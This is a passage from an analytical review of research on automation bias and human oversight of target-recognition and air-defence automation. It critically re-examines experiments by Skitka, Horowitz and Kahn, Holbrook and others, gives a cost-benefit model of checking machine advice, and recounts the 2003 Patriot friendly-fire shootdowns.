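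The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, which is harder to explain. The aid announced 94 percent of events and gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, but the students estimated both figures at about 82 percent or slightly lower. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But Skitka asked these questions after the trials, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

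Skitka repeated the task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, all with the aid, and the pairs did no better than the people working alone. The students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each kind. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so they were not just observing, but drone crews are usually busy too. Skitka also cites earlier work in which people on a watching task made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because each left some of the effort to the others.

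According to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, the term "automation bias" originated in a study of pilots in simulated flight, who made both omission and commission errors. Experiments with students, who are a poor stand-in for professionals, then replicated the result. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots of highly computerised airliners more careful by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported that they felt accountable, whether or not the study had made them so, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

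The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. In a strike, an operator who locked on to a mislabelled tractor might sincerely recall a turret and wrongly tell an investigator that they had checked the picture.

### Looking, and following the machine anyway

A person may follow a wrong instruction without looking at anything else, or may see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. Skitka treats these as competing explanations of commission errors. The first is complacency, and the second is automation bias in its narrower sense. Suppose again that the software labels a combine harvester as a rocket launcher. One operator reads the label and locks on. Another studies the picture, sees a long shape that could be a launcher, and trusts the label. Both strike the harvester, but a reminder to look could have helped only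 the first operator.

Alberdi and colleagues think that "complacency" misdescribes much of what happens when people rely on automation. They studied radiologists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention, and the radiologist decided whether to recall the patient for more tests. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the software helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. They also found signs of automation bias that complacency could not explain, and that could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool.

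A radiologist who would have recalled a patient with a doubtful X-ray if working alone may wait to see whether the software marks it, and let the patient go when it does not. This radiologist has examined the X-ray properly but now demands stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. False marks can also do harm because explaining each one away takes time, so a hurried reader may miss something elsewhere in the image, even though the software made no error there.

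A drone operator's standards could change in the same way. Without recognition software, an operator who saw a dark smudge beside a truck might circle for another look. With software that usually marks people as well as vehicles, the same operator may decide that an unmarked smudge is a shadow. The missing mark can tip the decision even though the operator saw the smudge and may not trust the software much.

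*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias even in people with only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and when checking the machine's answer was complicated. The prevailing view, based on studies like that of 1993, had been that people over-rely on automation when they have several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera associate the bias with mental load, whether from many tasks or from one hard one.

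The two findings are compatible because the checks required different amounts of work. In the flight simulations, a check was a glance at a gauge, which takes almost no effort for a person with free attention. Checking a diagnosis can mean redoing most of it, and identifying a vehicle in poor video seems much more like diagnosis. Relieving a drone operator of other duties would therefore remove one cause of over-reliance but leave the other, because the video would be just as hard to interpret.

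Lyell and Coiera also found that the research was fragmented, that studies differed widely in how they reported automation bias, and that few reported a statistically significant effect compared with a control condition. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell whether people would have made the same mistakes without the machine. This criticism applies to a good part of the literature, though not to Skitka's omission result.

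### What happens to skill and awareness

Leaving a task to a machine for months may affect how well a person can do it. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, pointed out the irony that a more advanced system may make the human contribution more crucial, even though the aim is to remove people from control. She was concerned that operators who have to take over when conditions become abnormal are left with the difficult cases, without the practice that ordinary ones would have provided.

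Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, looked for this effect in beginner drone pilots. Twenty students learned basic manoeuvres on an Air Force simulator of the Predator, a large armed drone. Half of them had an autopilot for some of the manoeuvres during the middle part of the training. Those students then did worse than the others at landing the aircraft, a new task that combined what they had practised. The result is fragile because each group had only ten students. It also concerns skills that people never fully acquired, rather than expert skills that fade.

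Blitch was trying to reproduce a finding from an earlier study by a group at the same university, in which people learned to run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Beginners with automation did better at first, but the advantage disappeared as everyone improved. When the researchers took the automation away, performance fell, though only among people whose automation had turned on by itself during training. Withdrawing it gradually did not prevent the drop.

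People who leave a task to automation can lose awareness of the situation before they lose the skill to do the task. Blitch reviews simulation research, some of it validated with working air traffic controllers, in which people who had left a task to automation took longer to notice and respond to a problem. The loss may not show while the automation works, because performance stays good until the person has to take over. An operator whose link returns after several minutes is in much the same position, and may have seconds to decide whether the attack should continue.

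The harm automation does seems to depend on which part of the work it takes over. Researchers often divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation along these lines improved routine performance but worsened people's awareness and their performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond helping people interpret a situation and began choosing what to do.

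In a strike, software that labels vehicles helps with interpretation, while software that ranks them and marks one for attack chooses an action. Based on these findings, an operator who confirms the software's choice should be less likely to notice a mistake than one who chooses among labelled vehicles. A target lock does not fit the scale well, because it automates the last stage but leaves the choice of target to the operator.

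Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict much about complicated workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with emergent behaviour that a laboratory task cannot anticipate. They prefer to study such workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find. Research on driving gives their caution some support. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe a mixed literature in which some studies found that partial automation produces an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others measured levels similar to those of manual driving. Most of the relevant evidence comes from simple systems, but a drone attack under jamming is probably closer to a complex one.

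Researchers have repeatedly found that both students and pilots using an imperfect automated aid miss events it does not announce and follow its instructions even when their own instruments contradict them. There is also good evidence that busy people monitor steady automation poorly. Researchers still disagree about whether "complacency" explains these results, how large the effects are in real work, and whether people who check less are making a mistake at all.

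### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation helps with that last dispute. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong in a given case, *d* the chance that a check catches the error in time, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check in the same units as the loss. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check, some errors still slip past, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and the operator pays *c* as well. Checking is better when *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

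*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and the effort of checking counts as a loss of 1 unit. If an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8 units and is not worth making. If the error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a check prevents an average loss of 8 units and is worth making. The break-even point is an error that causes a loss of 125 units. An operator who does not check is therefore not necessarily careless, but whether the decision is sound depends on numbers that the operator may have to guess.

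Operators can easily misjudge the error rate. If a system errs 2 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about 36 percent of operators (0.98⁵⁰) would see no error in 50 uses. At a loss of 100, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 1.25 percent, so all of these operators should check, but those who have seen no errors have the least reason to think so. Fifty uses without an error rule out only error rates above about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

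The 36 percent chance of an apparently perfect record holds only if the operator notices every error. If half of the errors go unnoticed, the chance rises to about 60 percent, and it rises further if strikes after link loss go unseen.

The relevant *p* is also the one for the current case. In the worked example of the vehicle park and the busy road, the same software's flags were wrong 5 percent of the time in the park and 51 percent of the time on the road. With *d* and *c* as before, a check is worthwhile in the park if a mistake would cause a loss of more than 25 units, and on the road if the loss would be more than about 2.5. An operator who learned in the park how far to trust the software will check far too little over the road by keeping the same habits.

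### Can it be reasonable not to look?

Several researchers have argued that monitoring automation less closely is often a sensible use of limited attention. Alberdi and colleagues report two versions of this argument. Neville Moray, a psychologist, complained that using the word "complacency" blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool's design. Wickens and Dixon held that operators know an aid is unreliable and depend on it anyway to save effort for other tasks, especially when they are busy.

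Judging whether someone monitors too little requires knowing how much monitoring would be right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to estimate this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It scores how people divide their attention and compares that with the best possible division. When the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which fits the usual account of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

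In that model the best way to monitor is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the rule above more reliable software should be checked less. The two disagree because they count different things as losses, so "optimal" monitoring cannot serve as a neutral standard until someone has justified the choice of losses.

Skitka's experiment is harder for defenders of rational reliance to explain. The checks took little effort and were nearly certain to work, since the gauges were always right, and the unaided students managed them while doing the same joystick task. If the aided students had been saving their attention for something else, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly, and they did not report less effort. They may have gained something the experiment did not measure, but on what it did measure, they gained little by checking less. However,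 the students had almost nothing to lose, so *L* was close to zero, and a critic could say that they behaved as the rule recommends.

For weapons, the larger difficulty is that how much checking is worthwhile depends on whose losses the operator counts. If a software error would lose the unit only one cheap drone, three seconds of checking may not be worthwhile for the unit, but it matters a great deal to a family parked beside the target truck. An operator who reasons correctly from the unit's losses can therefore check far less than the people near the target would want.

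The rule also leaves out two benefits of checking. Each check gives the operator some evidence about how often the software is wrong, and it keeps the operator in practice at reading the tactical picture. Both improve later decisions, so a person who weighs each check only by its effect on the current decision will check too little.

A failing link can make checking no longer worthwhile. Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a check has an expected benefit of 8 units and a burden of 1. As the picture breaks up, the share of errors a check catches, *d*, might fall to 20 percent, which would cut the expected benefit to 2. The burden might rise to 5 because the operator risks losing the drone while looking. A rational operator would then stop checking, just when the software's view of the target is hardest to confirm. Once the link is lost, a check can't catch any errors, so *d*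 is zero.

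## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

Skitka's students could check their aid against a gauge that was always right. Someone deciding whether an aircraft is hostile has only a picture, which may be poor, and has to weigh the machine's advice against their own reading of the picture. Three recent groups of researchers have tested how people do this, two of them using future military officers as participants. An older American experiment put one person in charge of several armed drones. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, people gave up their own judgment about two times in three when a machine's advice contradicted it, but in another, the machine's labels made no measurable difference.

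### Friend or foe, with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer.

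The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether its answer was right. The adviser was therefore right about half the time, however it was described.

Participants also answered questions about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent predicted chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn had expected this pattern. They explain it by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

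The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest scorer reached almost 0.9, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The three percentages do not measure automation bias, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A 25 percent rate could be too high or too low depending on which answers people changed. Better evidence of calibration comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with knowledge and experience of AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

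Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than chance have little reason to prefer their own answer to that of a well-tested adviser, whether machine or human. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after the algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Participants also deferred to human advice. When the adviser was described as well tested, they followed the human analyst most often, and they preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in testing.

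### The same wrong answers, counted two ways

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only advice from the algorithm and the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for a participant to work out the answer.

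Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516), and the young public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). A regression that also took account of AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex gave rates about twice as high, at 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent. By either measure, the public made the mistake a little over twice as often as the cadets.

The difference comes from which rounds each calculation includes. Every cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved advice from an algorithm, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with such advice, close to the 516 in the paper. The 3.9 percent is therefore almost certainly a share of all these rounds, including the half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8 percent for the cadets (20 of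 about 258) and 18.0 percent for the public (143 of about 796). The regression used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, and its results nearly match these figures. The higher figures better estimate the chance that a wrong label will mislead somebody.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct advice, and found nearly equal rates of 44.4 percent among cadets and 45.1 percent among the public. They concluded that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

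This conclusion is less secure than the one about wrong advice. The researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it, so a cadet who was right from the start could not count as following correct advice. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, the 229 "rejections" make up 89 percent of those rounds, a refusal rate that is hard to believe. Many of these cadets had probably given the right answer before they saw the advice.

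Practice scores allow a rough correction for rounds in which participants already agreed with the advice. Cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right and the young public 52 percent. If their first answers in the main rounds were as accurate, cadets already agreed with the advice in about 199 of their 258 rounds with correct advice and refused it in about 30 of the remaining 59, or 51 percent. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for the public. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and in such rounds it misled cadets about 10 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent. The estimates for the public cannot be exact, because they imply that people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. If 65 percent of the public's first answers were right, their refusal rate would be about 72 percent, still well above the cadets'. These estimates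 suggest that cadets were better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but only the participants' actual first answers could confirm this.

The reason the cadets did better is uncertain. The researchers point to military training and West Point's teaching about AI, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets also differed from the public sample in that they all attended an American academy, were more often male and more often studying science or engineering, and took the survey three years later. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey.

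The clearest difference between the groups is that cadets could identify the aircraft and the public mostly could not. The regression still finds a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. If every member of the public had guessed, their scores, as proportions, would have had a standard deviation of 0.22. The actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation in the public's scores could therefore have been luck, in which case the regression could not fully adjust for skill.

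Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's descriptive tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text does, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the young public, probably because the two count different rounds.) The researchers treat the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration, but in this experiment the extensively tested adviser was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that did not predict accuracy. A commander who authorises strikes based on a manufacturer's accuracy figure is likewise relying on a claim about the system.

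### Advice that nobody could check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants play drone operators. Participants saw eight grey images of destinations for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but they could not work out the answer by looking carefully, as they could in the easier rounds of the aircraft task.

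After each answer, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right. The researchers wanted people to make grave decisions while unsure of the facts, and did not intend the task as a model of how armed forces identify targets.

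Of the 558 participants, 135 did the task in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed with their identification, the laboratory group reversed it 58.3 percent of the time and the online group 67.3 percent. Before the robot responded, the laboratory group was 72.1 percent accurate and the online group 65.0 percent. In the cases where it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent. Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all the trials fell roughly half as much, by about 9 and 12 percentage points. The two groups reversed their decision to fire in 61.9 and 66.7 percent of disagreements.

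The robot's appearance and manner had little effect on how often participants changed their minds. A life-size machine in the room was no more persuasive than the same one projected on a screen. In the online experiment, participants reversed their decisions 65.1 percent of the time with a plain device that only displayed its opinion in a text box, against 67.9 percent with an animated humanoid that talked. This makes the result more relevant to strike drones, whose software shows a label and does not converse. Participants reversed more often when they thought the robot was intelligent and when they were unsure of themselves. In the laboratory, those who reversed had started with an average confidence of about 49 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not. Participants were also less likely to reverse if they had first identified the target as civilian, so the robot was less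 likely to talk them into a strike than out of one.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that one might have expected people to discount a machine that disagreed with them half the time. But it would have been hard for participants to work out that the advice was worthless. Let *a* be the person's accuracy and *b* the machine's, and suppose their errors are independent. With two possible answers they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

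*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

A person who is right 72 percent of the time will disagree with a random machine in 50 percent of cases, and with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time in about 32 percent. Over the 12 trials of this experiment, that is about six disagreements with the random machine and four with the accurate one, a difference few people would notice.

For a person who is only guessing, *a* is one half, and the formula gives one half whatever the value of *b*. Such a person will disagree with an excellent machine as often as with a useless one. An operator whose video has become too poor to read is nearly guessing, and so cannot learn how good the software is by comparing its labels with their own impressions.

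### Trainee officers who took no notice of the labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from Australia's army, navy and air force. Each played a gunner remotely operating a weapon to protect colleagues on foot. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot if they identified hostile intent. In half of the clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers overlaid text labels like those of recognition software, but the labels were sometimes wrong or missing.

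The labels had no statistically significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

For a figure in military clothing in the clear video, the researchers' model predicts a correct decision 94 percent of the time if the figure held a rifle and 32 percent if it held the camera. The model therefore predicts that about two in three trainees would shoot the person with the camera. For the clear clips with the cabin, it shows no gain from replacing a wrong label with a right one, although labels might have been expected to help most with the camera because of its unusual shape.

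The researchers also conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot, since decisions were correct 96.1 percent of the time when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9 percent when it was to shoot. That does not fit with how often trainees shot at the person with the camera. The figures make sense if 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 percent of shots were. On that reading, about three in ten shots were aimed at somebody holding a camera or a phone, and nearly four in ten in the blurred video.

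A finding of no effect from so small a group does not rule out a fairly large one. In the blurred clips, the estimated effects of the labels have standard errors of 0.3 or more in log-odds. If a trainee is right 70 percent of the time, the analysis could easily have missed a rise or fall of ten percentage points. In the same clips, trainees reported that the label had a negative influence on their decision in 45 percent of responses about wrong labels and a positive one in 38 percent of responses about right labels, although the analysis of their choices detected no influence. They also remained confident in both their right and wrong decisions.

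Many trainees said they had stopped trusting the software once they saw its first mistake. About half of the labels they saw were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible, even though it resembles algorithm aversion. The advice to the West Point cadets was also wrong half the time. When advice is worthless, whichever group listens to it less will look better calibrated. The same cadets and trainees might look stubborn if the software were right 95 percent of the time, because a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time would lose accuracy by overruling it.

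Neither military experiment therefore shows how future officers would treat good software. Together they are still some evidence that soldiers do not automatically follow a machine's advice, at least when they can see the object and have reason to trust what they see.

### Stopping a strike instead of choosing it

In all of these experiments a person gave the final answer. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, also tested an arrangement in which the machine fires unless a person objects. Twelve people, nine of them officer trainees or serving Air Force officers, each supervised four simulated strike drones. After at least 90 to 120 minutes of training, they ran two half-hour missions with 19 targets to destroy. New orders changed the plan 7 times in one mission and 13 times in the other.

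The four groups, each with three participants, received different amounts of help. The first had the schedule as a table, and the second had it as a coloured timeline. The third had a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. For the fourth, the computer armed and fired each drone's weapons itself when the rules of engagement allowed. It announced each action up to 30 seconds ahead, and the operator could veto it.

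Automatic firing performed best on several measures and had the shortest drone waiting times, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake. Although the performance score included a large penalty for each of these strikes, a unit looking only at the overall score would have judged the system good, as with Skitka's aided students.

The mistaken strikes probably happened because operators lost track. Under manual control, a drone whose operator is busy elsewhere circles its target without firing. Under automatic firing, it strikes unless somebody remembers to stop it, even if new orders have removed the target from the list. But only three people were tested at each level of automation, so one or two careless participants could account for much of the difference.

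Advice did not always help, and in the busier mission the group that received recommendations scored lowest. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to the display, which led operators to try to perfect all four drones' schedules at once instead of dealing with the next problem. Most of the drones' waiting time occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Better displays are unlikely to remove these delays, and the researchers concluded that there is a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

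### Why the results differ

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from how the studies calculate reversal rates. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of the cases in which the robot disagreed. The descriptive tables for the aircraft task give them as a share of all advice, and random advice contradicts a person half the time, however accurate that person is. If people almost never changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, as was the case with the robot, the 23 percent for the young public means that they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements, and the 14 percent for the cadets means about 28 percent.

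| Experiment | What people could look at while deciding | Feedback on their own accuracy | How often they gave way when advice disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory and online | An image whose marking they had to remember | None | 58 and 67 percent |
| Horowitz and Kahn, people up to 25 with some university education | A partly hidden aircraft | In practice rounds | About 46 percent (estimate) |
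| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | A partly hidden aircraft | In practice rounds | About 28 percent (estimate) |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, trainee officers | A 20-second video, clear or blurred | None, though some wrong labels were obvious | No measurable effect of labels |

People followed the machine less when they could see more for themselves. This agrees with Lyell and Coiera's finding that over-reliance appears when a check is hard to make, but a comparison between experiments with such different tasks is weak evidence. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence, and they point the same way. In the survey of nine countries, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds, which is a small effect. The robot's advice had the most influence on people who were unsure. Trainee officers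 who watched the blurred video were less likely to say that the labels had made no difference to them.

Skill has a similar effect to training, and the two are hard to separate. In the survey, people with no special training also changed their answers less if they had done well during practice. The cadets' low rate could therefore come from skill at identifying aircraft as much as from lessons about AI. Kahn and colleagues did not run an experiment that gave the lessons to only some cadets, which would separate the two effects.

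Feedback matters because it helps people judge whether to trust themselves or the machine. Practice rounds gave the cadets an idea of their own accuracy, and the Australian trainees could see that a label was wrong. The people advised by the robot did not know how good its judgment or their own was, and the online participants rated the robot more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9.

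If the pattern across the experiments holds for real operators, they will be least likely to reject wrong labels when a failing link has degraded the picture and they have to decide whether to lock on.

### Rare errors, long use and a broken link

The advice in the aircraft task, the robot experiment and the Australian clips was wrong about half the time, and no army would keep software that unreliable. With good software the danger is complacency, which Parasuraman and colleagues found after about 20 minutes of steady automation. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on their survey, and the Australian trainees spent about 20 minutes on their session, so nobody had time to see the long run of good advice that leads an operator to stop checking. The experiments measure how people treat advice from an unfamiliar source, and they may understate how far operators would follow software that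 has worked well for months.

The errors were also random, unlike many real ones. A poor image can mislead the operator and the software in the same way, so that both mistake a combine harvester for a rocket launcher. Their agreement is then weak evidence, but people treat it as confirmation. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on the 100-point scale, even though its agreement was uninformative.

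As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the aircraft task could not detect omission errors, because participants in the rounds without advice gave one answer and could not revise it. A low rate of following wrong advice therefore does not show that an operator would notice people the software has not marked.

The participants also had little at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course, and the people supervising four drones earned $10 an hour, with a $50 prize for the best performance. Real stakes might make operators check the machine's advice more carefully, or the stress might make them rely on it more, and these experiments cannot show which. The participants were not working drone crews either, and only ten of the 81 Australian trainees had ever operated a remote weapon system.

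None of these experiments cut the operator's link to a weapon. The closest case is the aircraft task's rounds without advice, when the researchers told participants that their team could not reach them. In those rounds the person's first answer stood without the machine's opinion, whereas a strike drone that loses its link carries on without the person. The four-drone simulation changed the plan by introducing new targets, new threats and a failure that forced an aircraft back to base, but not a lost connection. It would be easy to adapt, because its computer already fires unless someone objects. Researchers could block the veto without warning partway through some missions and record which strikes the operators had allowed to stand, which they would have stopped, and what they believed the drones had hit.

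## What air-defence accidents show about supervising automated fire

Since the 1980s, some real weapons have been able to fire unless a person objects, as the computer did in the four-drone simulation. The U.S. Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

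### The Tornado over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait on its return from a mission over Iraq. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its flight path met stored criteria. Those criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

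The crew could check the symbol with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The Tornado did not reply because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but it was also one of the features by which the computer recognised hostile missiles, so it had already helped to produce the symbol. The crew therefore had no independent evidence that the symbol was correct.

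The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal, citing a report by U.S. Central Command, reports that they were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The British board considered them fully trained, but for generic threats, not for recognising false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have been fatal if the track was a real missile, and their training gave them little reason to doubt that it was.

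The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery worked without its usual data links, not that it fired by itself. The case resembles link loss in one respect, because the crew had poor contact with their superiors and acted within rules of engagement that gave them advance permission to fire in self-defence. The British government told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004).

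It isn't clear which mode the battery was using. According to the British summary, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write in their Georgetown study that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrongly identified track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these incidents, a person gave the required authorisation and this did not prevent the error.

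### A precaution that made the second accident possible

The most detailed public account of the other shootdown is in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents. He reports that commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready.

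Electromagnetic interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

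The standby setting was meant to add a human decision, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The officer who gave the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. This failure differs from the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The director may have trusted the false track too readily, but an officer who doubted it could have given the same order to be ready while checking.

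An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley regards this as hindsight and says the crews did what their training had taught them. He has a stake in this view, since he had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents proved him right. But the British board also criticised the training, and the Army's board found that it emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

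### How approval became a formality

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for manual control. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced its crews' experience and training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

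Crews kept the authority to refuse a shot throughout this period, but their commanders had made refusal less likely. An inexperienced operator who had been told to trust the machine had to notice a mistake quickly, after a long period in which nothing had happened. The general in charge of air-defence training described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he doubts that even good training makes people reliable supervisors.

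Human approval improves on the computer's judgment only if people approve its wrong labels less often than its right ones. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 percent. He calls them all ballistic-missile engagements, although the computer classified the Tornado as another kind of missile. If crews approved every target the computer offered, 18 percent was also the computer's error rate. If they rejected many false targets, its error rate was higher and the crews were preventing accidents. The engagements alone can't show how much supervision achieved without a count of the targets crews rejected.

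After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, by luck, there were no more missiles to stop.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

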